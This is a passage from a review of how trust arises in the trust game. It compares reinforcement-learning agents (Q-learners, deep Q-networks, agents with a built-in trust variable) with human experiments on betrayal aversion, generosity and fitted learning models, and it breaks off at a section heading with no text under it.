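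The learning program already contains the multiplier and the fraction that the trustee returns if he repays, so it learns only how often he repays. Before the first round, its draws average 0.5, which is also the true repayment rate for a full transfer in every condition. The learner therefore starts with the right average estimate for the most important option, and experience makes it more certain. It has more to learn about small transfers when returns are linear or quadratic. With linear returns, for example, the trustee repays a transfer of 1 dollar only 5% of the time.

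The trustee in this program is a single instruction that draws a random number between 0 and 1 and repays if the number is below p. A slot machine that accepted the same stakes and paid out at the same odds would give the learner the same counts, and therefore the same policy. Nobandegani and colleagues call sending the whole endowment "complete trust", but this simulation can't show whether the learner would treat a person differently from a random device.

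### Why people send about half

Zheng and colleagues cite averages from many experiments, in which people send about 50% of their endowment and trustees return about 37% of what they receive. With a multiplier of 3, each dollar sent brings back $1.11 on average (0.37 × 3). Nobandegani and colleagues do not apply their formula to these figures, but it implies that their learner would send all 10 dollars to such a trustee, about twice what people send.

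The comparison is rough because the averages combine experiments with different rules, and the average return may not hold for every amount sent. A trustor who thought that trustees return a smaller share of large transfers could maximise her expected earnings by sending half, as in the example above. An average of one half could also come from a group in which some people send everything and others nothing. Experimenters could check this by looking at individual transfers, since the simulated cases predict that experienced trustors will mostly send everything or nothing.

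Attitudes to risk could also explain the gap. The learner maximizes its average earnings, so it will stake its whole $10 endowment on an even chance of $30 or nothing, which many people would refuse to do. Economists often describe a cautious person as someone for whom each extra dollar matters less the more she already has. If her satisfaction grew with the logarithm of her money, she would do best to send only $2.50 at these odds, even with the same information about the trustee as the learner.

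Like the learner in its first round, a person in a one-shot game has no experience of her trustee, so her choice should be compared with that round and not with the twenty-thousandth. The amount the learner sends in the first round depends on eleven random draws. The algorithm therefore does little to explain why people send what they do to a trustee they have never met.

### Partners that react

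Two decades earlier, researchers had simulated partners that react to the learner. *On Adaptive Emergence of Trust Behavior in the Game of Stag Hunt* (Fang, Kimbrough and colleagues, 2002) uses a game in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. If both hunt the stag, each earns 5. If both hunt hares, each earns 1. If one hunts the stag and the other hunts a hare, the stag hunter earns nothing and the hare hunter earns 3.

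Their learner used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that stores a separate value for each action in each situation. Here the situation was what the two players had done in the previous round. The opponent followed one of eight fixed strategies, including tit-for-tat, which cooperates at first and then copies the learner's last move. After 500 rounds, the learner always cooperated with a tit-for-tat opponent and never with one that always defected. When Fang and colleagues extended the learner's memory from one round to four, it settled into cooperation with tit-for-tat after about 180 rounds instead of almost 500.

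A tit-for-tat opponent follows a fixed rule, but unlike a slot machine, it responds to what the learner has just done, so the learner can earn better treatment by cooperating. Even so, Fang and colleagues described their results as "trust-like behavior". They used "trust" to mean cooperative behaviour, following a convention in game theory. They wrote that they could not rule out that their mechanism produced only a functional equivalent of trust, so they made no definite claims about trust itself.

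Cooperation is also easier to learn in the stag hunt than in the trust game. A hunter whose partner is going after the stag earns 5 by joining him and 3 by leaving, but a trustee who has received money always earns more in that round by keeping it.

### When both players learn

Zheng and colleagues model this harder problem with two Q-learners that play each other repeatedly and swap roles after each round, so each keeps one table of values for playing as trustor and another for playing as trustee. The trustor either sends the whole stake or keeps it, and the trustee either returns half of what it receives or keeps it all. With a stake of 10 dollars and a multiplier of 3, a trustor that sends the stake gives the trustee 30 dollars. If the trustee returns half, both finish with 15. If it keeps everything, it has 30 and the trustor has nothing. If the trustor sends nothing, the trustor has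 10 and the trustee has nothing.

Each table has a row for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round and a column for each of the two actions. After a round, the player corrects the value of the action it took:

new value = old value + learning rate × (reward + discount factor × best value in the next situation − old value).

This is the rule for learning from reward prediction errors, with an added term for what the player can expect to earn later. Suppose a trustor values sending at 100 and the trustee then keeps the money, so the reward is 0. If the best value in the next situation is 90 and the discount factor is 0.9, the prediction error is 0 + 0.9 × 90 − 100 = −19. The value of sending then falls to 98.1 with a learning rate of 0.1, or to 82.9 with a rate of 0.9.

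In their main simulation, Zheng and colleagues set the learning rate at 0.1 and the discount factor at 0.9, and had players choose at random 1% of the time. Trust fell at first because trustees learned that keeping the money earned them more than returning half of it, and trustors responded by no longer sending any. The trend reversed after about 100 rounds. With no money arriving, trustees earned no more by keeping than by repaying, and they began to choose repayment more often. Trustors began to send to those who did, and each change made the other more profitable. In the end, trustees almost always repaid, and trustors sent money if the trustee had chosen to repay in the previous round and withheld it otherwise.

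The figure of 100 rounds depends partly on how the simulation was set up. To save time, Zheng and colleagues started with a much higher learning rate and much more random choice, then gradually reduced both. By their formula, players were still choosing at random 40% of the time in round 100. With both settings fixed from the start, the players reached the same result but took much longer. Even with the faster schedule, behaviour took about a million rounds to become fully stable.

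The reversal depended on both the low learning rate and the high discount factor. With a learning rate of 0.9, trustees did not retain the lesson that keeping the money leads trustors to stop sending. With a discount factor of 0.1, the loss of future payments hardly mattered. If agents did not change roles, and a trustee who kept the money once never received any again, repaying in every round at a discount factor of 0.9 would be worth 15 + 0.9 × 15 + 0.81 × 15 + ..., or $150, compared with $30 for keeping the money once. At 0.1, repaying would be worth only $16.67, so the trustee would do better to keep the money. The simulated trustors were more forgiving, so the real incentive to repay was weaker.

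Random behaviour also reduced trust. The more often players accidentally departed from their learned choices, the less often they ended up sending and repaying money.

Zheng and colleagues then varied the multiplier and the share that the trustee returned. Trust developed only if the share times the multiplier was at least about 1, the same condition that Nobandegani and colleagues give for a trustee who always repays. Trustees stopped repaying when it meant returning more than about 80% of the money, whatever the multiplier. Self-interest seems enough to explain this limit, which Zheng and colleagues interpret as a desire for a fair division. The agents' rewards contain only their own earnings, and a trustee who must return 80% earns as much by keeping the money once as by honouring five transfers. A larger multiplier raises both amounts in the same proportion, so it does not change the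 comparison.

In the simulation, unlike in the real game, the trustee chooses between repaying and keeping even when he has received nothing, and the trustor can base her next decision on that choice. A trustee who has lost the trustor's confidence can therefore regain it by choosing to repay money he never received. In the real game, a trustor who sends nothing doesn't find out what the trustee would have done, so the simulated players probably recover from distrust more easily than two people would.

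Zheng and colleagues present the model as an explanation of why people send money when standard theory predicts they will not. But that prediction is for strangers who meet once, and their agents meet the same partner repeatedly. The model shows that simple learners can find a mutually profitable arrangement with a regular partner without working it out in advance.

### Deep networks trained on each other

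A table of values becomes impractical when players can send many amounts and remember many rounds, because each combination needs its own row. A deep Q-network replaces the table with a neural network that takes the recent history as input and estimates the value of each action. It can therefore respond sensibly to new histories that resemble ones it was trained on.

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Building Socially Intelligent AI Systems*, trained agents of this kind to play the trust game against each other, without giving them any data about human behaviour. They report that "under certain conditions" the agents acted in ways "qualitatively similar" to the people in published trust game experiments, meaning that the general pattern was alike but the amounts were not necessarily the same. The abstract of a talk on the same research, *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2022), made a stronger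 claim, describing the agents' actions as "close to decisions by human subjects".

The conditions are much like those in Zheng and colleagues' model. Wu and colleagues, quoted in UNSW BusinessThink's *Building socially intelligent AI*, say that the agents developed humanlike behaviour when they learned "as fixed partners". The level of cooperation depended on how many past rounds the agents could remember and how much weight they gave to future rewards, though neither relationship was linear.

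Wu and colleagues call these findings "eerily similar" to findings in people. The agents had never seen any human choices, so they cannot have copied the pattern, which makes the similarity more interesting than it would be in a program trained on records of human play. Profit could still explain it. Repaying a regular partner is profitable for anyone who values future income, so even two quite different learners would be expected to do it if both respond to profit. Comparing agents with people on betrayal aversion would be a stricter test, because betrayal aversion does not increase earnings.

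### Agents with a variable named trust

In the simulations so far, "trust" is a name that researchers give to the agents' behaviour. Other designers put a quantity called trust into the agent itself. In Chen, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *In Trust We Survive*, this quantity is a number between −1 and 1 that the agent updates after each step:

change in trust = a × support − b × dissatisfaction + c × (long-run trust − current trust).

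Support measures how favourable the latest outcome was for the agent, and dissatisfaction measures harm, risk or unfairness. The last term moves trust back towards its long-run level, and the weights a, b and c set how much each term counts. Suppose the weights are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.1, current trust is 0.6 and long-run trust is 0.4. An outcome that scores 0.5 for both support and dissatisfaction changes trust by 0.1 − 0.2 − 0.02 = −0.12, to 0.48.

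That small drop matters because the agent has a trust threshold of 0.5. When trust is above the threshold and conditions are stable, the agent mostly repeats actions that have worked well. Otherwise, it explores more. It also explores more when its trust has recently varied a lot.

Chen and colleagues tested the method in three games. In the first, agents gathered resources from a shared grid whose squares needed time to recover after each harvest. Over 30 runs, agents with the trust variable had fewer conflicts and left more resources behind than agents that used the same learning method without it. In the second, four agents occupied the floors of a tower, and a platform carried four units of food down from the top. Each agent could eat up to two units, so greedy agents near the top could starve those below. Chen and colleagues report that agents with the trust variable kept survival high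 and cooperated again after the experimenters had forced them to be greedy for long periods. In the third, the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents cooperated with partners that did the same and avoided lasting exploitation by those that did not.

These results show that the variable is useful, but not that it represents trust in anyone. The method does not track who did what, and the agent infers its trust from things such as the amount of food left. If a field recovered because of rain, the agent's trust would rise just as it would if the other agents had taken less food. Renaming the variable "recent conditions" would not change the agent's behaviour. The improvement may also come from better timing of exploration, which is one of the main things the variable controls.

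In *Developing Targeted Communication through a Trust Factor in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Di Rienzo, Frattolillo and colleagues instead define their trust factor as predictive reliability, which is close to reliance as philosophers use the term. In *Interpersonal trust modelling through multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Frey and Martinez (2024) object that many models compute trust from agents' ratings of one another. They argue that reputation is related to trust but does not capture all of its characteristics.

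A built-in variable has one advantage over a label for behaviour, which is that researchers can change it directly and observe the effect. They could raise an agent's trust value while keeping its partner's record the same, and see whether the agent takes greater risks with that partner. The result would bear on trust in the partner only if the agent had a separate value for each partner, and that value responded to why the partner had behaved as it did.

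### From a possible mechanism to the human one

The simulations show that learning from reward can be enough to produce large transfers. The agents need no kindness, social norms or feelings, and most have no model of the partner's mind. The fact that people send money is therefore not enough to show that they have these things. Conditions such as long memory, concern for the future and a regular partner also matter in the simulations.

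These simulations do not establish that people learn to trust in this way. Nobandegani and colleagues used counts of repayments, Zheng and colleagues used tables of values, and Wu and colleagues used neural networks, and all three methods can lead an agent to send money. A person could also behave this way by reasoning about the advantages of a lasting partnership, without any trial and error. Zheng and several co-authors acknowledge in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* that the basic principles of their approach still need more direct testing in behavioural experiments, and that other models of learning and limited rationality may reproduce the same patterns.

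One reason to doubt the learning account is that people send money to strangers straight away, whereas Zheng and colleagues' agents need many rounds with a partner first. A defender of the account can reply that people have learned from a lifetime of dealing with neighbours, shops and colleagues that cooperation usually benefits them, and that they bring the habit of cooperating into the laboratory.

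This reply is plausible, but it goes beyond what the model contains. When Zheng and colleagues extended their simulation to 50 players in a line, each playing with two neighbours, they found that trust developed separately in each pair, so a player could trust one neighbour and not the other. Players in this model therefore cannot carry trust over to a stranger. A learner that grouped its partners could treat a new one as a typical member of a group, but researchers would then have to show that people group partners as the model assumes.

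The review also cites experimental evidence that concern for the future affects trust in people. Experienced players trusted much less when they knew the repeated game would last a fixed number of rounds than when it had no definite end. This fits the finding that agents with a low discount factor do not learn to trust, but the causes differ. In the simulations, the programmer chooses the discount factor. The agents' tables contain nothing about how many rounds remain, so the agents would play the last round like any other even if someone told them it was the last.

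## One-shot experiments that separate trust from risk-taking and generosity

People who play the trust game once with a stranger send about half their money on average. Records of individual transfers show whether that average comes from some people sending everything and others sending nothing. To find out why people send anything, experimenters have built control games that each remove one reason for sending.

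### The original experiment

Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe put 32 trustors in one room and 32 trustees in another, all undergraduates at the University of Minnesota. Neither the other players nor the experimenters could find out who had sent what. According to EconPort, the trustors sent $5.16 on average. Of the 32, 25 sent part of their $10, five sent all of it, and two sent nothing.

The trustees were more sharply divided. Of the 28 whose trustors had sent more than a dollar, 12 returned a dollar or nothing, and 12 returned more than the trustor had sent. The average return was $4.66, which left trustors 50 cents worse off than if they had kept their money. Ashraf et al. (2006) point out in *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness* that many later experiments found the same thing, and that people who regarded trust purely as an investment "would keep making bad investments".

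Some amounts were profitable on average, however. Trustors who sent $5 got back an average of $7.17 and finished with $12.17, while those who sent all $10 finished with $10.20. A program that played thousands of rounds against these trustees would probably learn to send a mid-sized amount, because that earned the most. A partial transfer therefore does not prove that a trustor had a motive other than profit. But only six trustors sent $5 and five sent $10, so the averages are rough, and none of the trustors could have known them in advance.

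In a second treatment, 28 new trustors and their trustees first read a summary of what the original players had done. Although the summary showed that many trustees had kept the money, the new trustors sent slightly more than the original ones, $5.36 on average, and half of them sent either $5 or $10, the amounts that had brought the best returns. Trustees changed their behavior more, returning about 40% of what they received instead of 30%, so trustors now made an average profit of $1.10. When *The Impact of Financial Histories on Individuals and Societies* repeated this treatment and extended it over several sessions, the effects of the summary were weaker and mixed.

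### How much the setting changes the averages

*Trust games* (Johnson and Mislin, 2011) combined 162 replications of the experiment, with more than 23,000 participants in total. The averages quoted earlier, about half sent and 37% returned, come from this paper.

These averages depend on how experimenters run the game and who plays it. Trustors sent less when payment was random, so that a decision might not count for real money, when their partner was simulated, and in Africa compared with North America. Trustees returned a smaller share when the multiplier was lower, when they played both roles, and when they were students. *Trust games* found no significant effect of the double-blind procedure that Berg and colleagues used, so people do not seem to send money mainly to impress the experimenter.

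Johnson and Mislin's *Cultures of Kindness*, an earlier version of the analysis, covered 84 experiments. Differences in experimental procedure explained roughly 40% of the variance in trust and 30% of the variance in trustworthiness. Comparisons between an artificial agent and "the human average" should therefore use people who played under the same rules.

The result for simulated partners has two possible explanations. People may trust a program less than a person, or they may see no point in being generous to a program, since nobody benefits from the money it receives. The meta-analysis cannot separate these explanations, because trust and generosity are both reasons to send money in the trust game.

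### Sending when nothing can come back

*How to identify trust and reciprocity* (Cox, 2004) used three games, each played by different people, and compared two of them to separate trust from generosity. One was the usual trust game, in which both players started with 10 dollars. The other was the same except that the second player could not return anything. Cox took the difference between the average amounts sent in these two games as the amount that people sent because they trusted.

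Trustors sent an average of $5.97 in the trust game and $3.63 in a second game where the recipient could not send anything back. The $2.34 difference was statistically significant, but trustors in the second game still sent about 60% as much as those in the first. Of the 30 people in the second game, 19 gave something and four gave all $10. Both players started with the same amount, so the givers had no inequality to correct.

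An agent whose reward is its own money, such as the learner that Nobandegani and colleagues simulated, would send nothing in the second game once it had learned that the money never came back. It could match people's average in the trust game and still send about $3.60 less than they do in this one.

Cox's third game did the same for trustees. Each pair started with the amounts that a pair in the trust game had held after the transfer, but the person in the trustor's position had made no choice. People in the trustee's position gave $2.06 on average, compared with $4.94 in the trust game. More than half of what trustees return therefore seems to be a response to the trustor's choice, and the rest is generosity or a dislike of unequal outcomes.

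The size of the trust component is much less certain than these figures make it look. An earlier draft, *Implications of Game Triads for Observations of Trust and Reciprocity* (Cox, 2000), made the same comparison with different participants and found almost no difference.

| Experiment | Sent in the trust game | Sent when nothing could be returned | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cox, earlier draft | $6.00 | $5.81 | $0.19 |
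| Cox, published experiment | $5.97 | $3.63 | $2.34 |

The draft concluded that the experiment gave no evidence of trust. One procedural difference is that the earlier experiment used a coin flip to decide whether this decision or a later one would count. Because the decision had an even chance of not counting, giving money away had a lower expected cost, but this was true of both games.

Chance alone may explain the discrepancy. With about 30 people in each group and standard deviations of nearly 4 dollars, the published experiment is compatible with a true difference from about 40 cents to $4.30. For the draft, the same calculation gives roughly −$1.10 to $1.50. The ranges overlap, so both experiments could have measured the same modest effect. A larger replication would help, but *Revisiting Trust and Reciprocity* (2023) is only a registered plan for a replication and extension of Cox's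 experiment. The evidence for the trustees' response is stronger, because it was significant in both of Cox's experiments.

The subtraction also assumes that people have fixed preferences about money for themselves and for others, and bring the same ones to both games. One of the journal's referees objected that people may apply different ideas of fairness in the two games, in which case the difference would partly reflect a change of norm. Another objection was that a trustor might hold money back in the trust game because she would feel angry and betrayed if the trustee kept it, whereas nobody can betray her in the second game. If so, her trust is greater than the subtraction implies, because some of it goes towards overcoming the fear of betrayal. Cox accepted that this would make the test conservative. The comparison also can't measure an individual's trust, since nobody played both games.

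### When a person decides and when chance decides

Cox's design does not rule out that trustors simply like to gamble. *Trust, Risk and Betrayal* (Bohnet and Zeckhauser, 2004) addressed this with a control that offered people the same risk, except that a random device decided the outcome instead of a trustee.

In their trust game, the trustor could take a safe option that gave both players 10 dollars. If she left the decision to the trustee, he could choose 15 dollars for each of them, or 22 for himself and 8 for her. The experimenters asked for her minimum acceptable probability, the lowest chance of getting 15 dollars at which she would give up the safe 10, rather than asking her directly whether she would trust him.

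A trustor who cared only about her average earnings would work it out as follows. If p is the probability that the trustee chooses the equal split, trusting brings her

15p + 8(1 − p) = 8 + 7p dollars.

This equals 10 when p is 2/7, or about 0.29, so she should accept any probability above that. If she asks for 0.50, she requires an average of $11.50 to take the risk.

To give trustors a reason to answer honestly, the experimenters compared each answer with the share of trustees who had chosen the equal split, a figure the trustors did not know. If the share was at least as high as the trustor's minimum, she was matched with a trustee and received whatever he had chosen. Otherwise she got the safe $10. Her answer could not change the odds. Suppose she would accept 0.35 but says 0.50, hoping for better odds, and the true share is 0.40. She gets $10 and misses a gamble worth $10.80 on average.

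In the two control conditions, chance decided between the two outcomes, with the same unknown probability. In one, a second person received the trustee's payoffs but made no decision, and people asked for a probability of about 0.32. In the other, there was no second person, and people asked for about 0.37. When the trustee decided, they asked for 0.54.

All of these figures are above 0.29, which suggests some caution about risk. But caution about risk cannot explain why people asked for so much more when a person made the decision, because the payoffs and the odds were the same. Concern for the other player's earnings cannot explain it either, because those were also the same in the condition with a passive recipient. At these payoffs, the rise from 0.32 to 0.54 means that people wanted an extra $1.54 on average to accept a risk that came from a person. Bohnet and Zeckhauser attributed this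 increase to betrayal aversion. Bohnet, Greig and colleagues (2008), in *Betrayal Aversion*, later used the same method in Brazil, China, Oman, Switzerland, Turkey and the United States, and generally found that people asked for better odds from a person than from chance.

This is the first of the five tests described earlier. People on average pass it, but a learner that stores only payoffs or repayment rates would fail it.

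### Trusting strangers at poor odds

In *Do People Trust Too Much or Too Little?* (2009), the psychologists Detlef Fetchenhauer and David Dunning asked students what proportion of their fellow students would return money, and measured how willing the students were to gamble. The students considerably underestimated how many would return it, but they still trusted more often than their low expectations and attitude to gambling could justify.

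In *Betrayal Aversion versus Principled Trustfulness* (2012), Fetchenhauer and Dunning told participants the chance of a good outcome, which was either a little below even or about four in five. Some participants decided whether to trust a stranger, and others decided whether to enter an equivalent lottery. The odds affected decisions about trust much less than decisions about the lottery. When the odds were poor, more people were willing to trust a stranger than to enter the lottery.

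If people dislike being betrayed, they should be more reluctant to risk money on a person than on a lottery, but in Fetchenhauer and Dunning's study they were less reluctant. The results probably conflict because the studies asked different questions. Bohnet and Zeckhauser asked people to set a threshold for trustees in general. A high threshold insults nobody in particular, and some people may answer with the proportion of trustees who ought to behave well. Fetchenhauer and Dunning asked for a yes or no about one person, and saying no amounts to telling that person he looks dishonest.

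Dunning and colleagues (2014) argued for an explanation of this kind in *Trust at Zero Acquaintance*. Across six studies, they found that people thought they should trust the stranger, whether or not they wanted to, and that anxiety and guilt about refusing accounted for a good part of the excess trust. Trust fell sharply when the other person's character was no longer at issue.

Both effects could exist in the same person. She may dread betrayal, which raises the odds she requires when she thinks about trustees in general, and also feel obliged to show respect, which makes it hard to refuse a particular trustee. If the obligation makes her less sensitive to the odds, it will matter most when the odds are poor and she would otherwise refuse. This would fit both sets of results, but it is a conjecture until an experiment varies both the question and the odds with the same participants. Brain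 imaging studies, which have looked for responses to betrayal in a region called the insula, offer separate evidence.

The disagreement makes it harder to say what an artificial agent should do to resemble a person. Under one procedure, people demand better odds from a person than from a random device, and under the other they accept worse odds. People treat the two differently under both procedures, so an agent that never does so would not match the human results from either.

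### What survey answers predict

*Measuring Trust* (Glaeser, Laibson and colleagues, 2000) reported the finding mentioned earlier, that survey answers about trust predict returning money better than sending it. Harvard undergraduates filled out a long survey and played a trust game three or four weeks later. The trustor had 15 dollars, and the experimenter doubled whatever she sent. The two players met before the game, and some pairs were already friends.

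Trustors who said on the standard question that most people can be trusted sent only 22 cents more than the others, a difference well within the range of chance. But the standard error was about a dollar, so the real difference could be 2 dollars. The design also left little variation to predict, because 71% of trustors sent the full 15 dollars.

More specific questions predicted transfers better. Trustors who disagreed with the statement "you can't trust strangers anymore" sent $2.21 more than those who agreed, and questions about strangers predicted transfers only between players who were strangers to each other. Glaeser and colleagues also asked how often people lent money or possessions to friends and left their door unlocked. An index of this past behaviour had a weak correlation of 0.22 with the amount sent, which suggests that a transfer partly reflects something stable about the person.

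A second measure of trust came from an auction. An experimenter offered to drop an envelope containing 10 dollars, addressed to the participant, in a public place, and asked how much that was worth to them. A high valuation implies confidence that whoever finds the envelope will send it on. Students who said they had once benefited from an anonymous stranger's generosity valued the envelope 88 cents more, which suggests that they learned their beliefs from experience. But valuations correlated only weakly with transfers in the trust game (0.16).

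Among trustees, an index of three general survey questions about other people correlated at 0.34 with the share returned, but trustees' statements about their own trustworthiness did not predict that share. Glaeser and colleagues suggest that people asked about others may judge them by themselves, so those who would repay assume that others would too. An agent's answer to a general question about trust is poor evidence of how much it will risk, which matters when researchers put such questions to language models.

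Glaeser and colleagues also found no relationship between transfers and two signs of generosity, volunteering and giving to the poor. This is hard to reconcile with Cox's finding that generosity accounts for much of the transfer. Meeting their partners may have changed why people sent money, or people who give to charity may not be the ones who give to fellow students.

Trustors were also poor at predicting whom they could rely on. Trustees returned a markedly smaller share to trustors of a different nationality, but trustors did not send significantly less to trustees of a different nationality. A learner with enough experience of both groups would have sent less to partners of a different nationality.

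Later work has used far larger samples to compare groups. *Sex Differences in Trust and Trustworthiness*, a meta-analysis of 77 papers on the trust game with 17,082 participants from 23 countries, found that men sent somewhat more than women and that the two returned similar shares. The difference in amounts sent was small compared with the variation within each sex. In Cox's trust game, for example, six people sent nothing and 13 sent everything, although all had the same instructions and the same information about their partners.

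### Human signatures

These experiments suggest four features to look for in an artificial trustor:

- Partial transfers. Many people send some of their money and keep the rest, including 25 of the 32 trustors in the original experiment and 13 of the 32 in Cox's. The share varies with the rules, and most of the Harvard students sent everything.
- Dependence on who controls the outcome. People treat a risk that comes from a person differently from the same risk from a random device, although the direction depends on how the experimenter asks.
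- Giving without any hope of return. Most people in Cox's published experiment sent money to someone who could not send any back.
- Wide differences between individuals. People with identical instructions send anything from nothing to everything, and their past behaviour predicts a little of the difference. Random variation in one agent's choices would not reproduce this, because it would not persist from one situation to the next.

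## Learning models fitted to people's choices over repeated rounds

People who play the trust game many times with one partner can change how much they send as they see what comes back. To find out how they do this, researchers write possible mechanisms as mathematical models and check which one best fits people's choices round by round. In some models, the player learns from prediction errors, as the simulated agents of Zheng and colleagues do. In others, the player infers the partner's motives. If the prediction-error models fit best, that would support the claim that people and machines come to trust in the same way.

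### Turning a learning rule into a prediction

The simplest model stores one number for each trustee, the probability that he will return money. Suppose a trustor starts at 0.5 and has a learning rate of 0.2. If the trustee returns money, the prediction error is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and her expectation rises by a fifth of that, to 0.60. If he keeps the money in the next round, the error is 0 − 0.60 = −0.60, and her expectation falls to 0.48.

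The model also needs a rule that turns expectations into choices. In the game used by Li, Hao and colleagues (2021), in *How Adolescents and Adults Learn About Changes in the Trustworthiness of Others*, the trustor has 5 yuan and either keeps it or sends it all. The experimenter triples it to 15, and the trustee either returns half, which is 7.5 yuan, or keeps everything. At an expectation of 0.60, sending is worth 0.60 × 7.5 = 4.50 yuan on average, a little less than keeping the 5. People do not always take the better option, so modellers usually convert the difference in value into a probability with the softmax rule:

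probability of sending = 1 / (1 + e^(−(value of sending − value of keeping) / β)).

The parameter β sets how random the choices are. If β is 1, the trustor in the example sends with a probability of 0.38.

To fit the model to a person, a researcher looks for the parameters that maximize the likelihood, which is the product of the probabilities the model gives to each of the person's choices. For example, a trustor might send money and be repaid, send again and lose it, and then keep her 5 yuan. The table shows how probable these choices are under two learning rates.

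| Round | Her choice | Probability at a learning rate of 0.2 | Probability at a learning rate of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | sends | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 2 | sends | 0.38 | 0.85 |
| 3 | keeps | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| All three | | 0.067 | 0.18 |

Tossing a coin would produce these choices with probability 0.125, so the model does worse than a coin at the lower learning rate and better at the higher one. Products of many probabilities become tiny, so researchers usually report the logarithm of the likelihood. Here it is −2.70 at a learning rate of 0.2 and −1.69 at 0.8, where a value closer to zero means a better fit.

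A model with more parameters will nearly always fit better, even if the extra ones capture only noise, so researchers penalize each extra parameter when comparing models. Li and colleagues used the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which is twice the number of parameters minus twice the log-likelihood, so lower scores are better. Their best model had separate learning rates for gains and losses and scored 62.74. A larger model also let those rates differ between the two halves of the game, which took four more parameters, and scored 68.07. Without the penalty, the scores would have been about 52.7 and 50.1, so the larger model fitted slightly better, but not by enough to offset its additional penalty of 8 points. Random guessing on each person's 72 choices would have scored about 100.

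A good score shows only that a model did better than the others it was compared with. Researchers can also generate artificial choices from known parameter values and check that the fitting procedure recovers those values. If it doesn't, an estimated learning rate reveals little about the person. They can also simulate whole games with the fitted parameters, since even the best-scoring model may fail to reproduce an obvious pattern in people's behavior.

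### Gains, losses and forgiveness

Li and colleagues had 36 adolescents and 36 adults play a trust game with two trustees. They told participants that the trustees were people from earlier sessions, but a program decided the returns. One trustee repaid 70% of the time and the other 30% in the first half of the game, and both repaid 50% of the time in the second half.

In the best model, the average learning rates with the trustee who got worse were 0.47 after losses and 0.15 after gains. They were 0.57 and 0.18 with the trustee who improved. A loss shifted expectations about three times as much as an equally surprising gain. Adults had higher learning rates than adolescents and distinguished more between the two trustees.

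Participants sent money to the trustee who got worse about as often as before, although such high learning rates after losses would be expected to make them abandon him. Their average rating of his trustworthiness did fall, from 5.8 to 4.4 on a nine-point scale. They also sent money more often to the trustee who had improved. Neither choice was profitable, because a trustor in this game breaks even only if the trustee repays two times in three. At 50%, she loses 1.25 yuan per transfer on average.

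Li and colleagues suggest that people forgive a partner because cooperation may benefit them later. Participants had noticed the decline but did not act on it. A model that derives choices from expected earnings can account for this only by treating the choices as partly random. The fitted value of β averaged 0.96, just below the maximum allowed value of 1, which suggests that a higher limit would have fitted better and might have changed the estimated learning rates.

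### Prior beliefs and social preferences

A modeller can represent a trustor's initial opinion of her partner as her starting expectation, but its influence soon fades. If two trustors start with expectations of 0.8 and 0.5, see the same outcomes and have a learning rate of 0.2, their expectations will differ by 0.03 after ten rounds. A first impression that still influences a trustor's choices after that must be affecting how she learns, for example by making her discount evidence against it.

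There is some evidence that people's earlier impressions of a partner affect how much they trust that partner during the game. *Trust learning in the repeated trust game*, a literature review by Duncan, Sganzerla and colleagues (2025), reports that Chang and colleagues (2010) found that initial judgements of trustworthiness and later experience interacted throughout the game. Li and colleagues describe another experiment in which people first played a ball-tossing game where one fictional partner rarely passed them the ball. In the trust game that followed, they sent this partner less money than they sent the others, although all the partners returned money at the same rate.

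Models can also include concern for the other player. Duggins, Stewart and Eliasmith (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning, Social Value Orientation, and Decision Making*, defined an agent's reward as

own earnings + a × partner's earnings − b × difference between their earnings,

where a and b measure altruism and dislike of inequality. Suppose the trustor sends 5 of her 10 coins, so the trustee has 15. If both weights are 0.5, keeping everything is worth 15 + 2.5 − 5 = 12.5 to him, and returning 5 coins is worth 10 + 5 − 0 = 15. He therefore returns 5 coins even in the last round.

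Duggins and colleagues trained two kinds of learning agent, some with social preferences and some without, and compared them with 198 people. Each person played 30 games of five rounds against programs that responded to generosity with generosity and to greed with greed. Agents with social preferences were more generous than those without, and they less often kept everything in the last round. People who said they had tried to earn a high score for both players differed from selfish people in the same two ways.

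But the agents with social preferences matched these people's choices no better than the selfish agents did. When the trustee was greedy, prosocial people occasionally sent everything and quickly stopped when little came back, whereas the agents kept sending small amounts. People also developed coherent strategies in about 15 games, while the agents took 200 to 400. Duggins and colleagues did not fit the weights to individual people. Their study therefore shows that social preferences can produce some human tendencies, but it does not test how well a fitted model would predict a particular person's choices.

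### A model of the other player's mind

Theory-of-mind models of the trust game start with what each player wants. Researchers developed them for a version in which the same two people play ten rounds and the trustor receives 20 units in each. Hula, Montague and Dayan (2015), in *Monte Carlo Planning Method Estimates Planning Horizons during Interactive Social Exchange*, assume that a player who earns more than the partner feels guilt, which reduces the value of the outcome:

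value = own earnings − guilt × (own earnings − partner's earnings).

If the trustor sends all 20 units, the trustee receives 60. For a trustee with a guilt of 0.4, keeping everything is worth 60 − 0.4 × 60 = 36 and an even split is worth 30, so in a single round he would prefer to keep everything. Each unit he keeps beyond an even split widens the gap between their payoffs by two, so he prefers the even split only if his guilt is above 0.5. Hula and colleagues use three types of player, with guilt of 0, 0.4 and 1.

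Neither player knows the other's type, so each has to infer it. The trustor starts by giving each type a probability of one third. Suppose she believes that the three types would return half the money with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, and the trustee does return half. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs from evidence, would change her beliefs to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. The model uses a more cautious approximation. It gives each type a starting weight of 1 and adds the probability that this type would have acted as the trustee did. The weights become 1.1, 1.2 and 1.7, so her beliefs become 0.275, 0.30 and 0.425. She now suspects that he is a guilty type, but she is far from sure.

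Players also differ in their depth of thought. A level 0 trustor tries to work out what the trustee is like, but does not consider that he is also forming a view of her. A level 1 trustor assumes that her partner is at level 0, and a level 2 trustor assumes that he is at level 1. The level 2 trustor therefore expects him to learn from her transfers and to choose his returns partly to influence her. If he is generous early on, she considers that he may be building her confidence to exploit it.

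Each player has a planning horizon, the number of future rounds the player considers. The model adds up the expected value of each possible action over those rounds, allowing for the partner's likely reactions, and converts the totals into choice probabilities with softmax.

The model has no quantity called trust. *A model of risk and mental state shifts during social interaction*, which extends this approach, describes trust as emerging while the two players interact. A trustor sends money because she has inferred what her partner wants and predicted what he will do, which is close to what Castelfranchi and Falcone require of someone who trusts.

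### Xiang and colleagues' comparison

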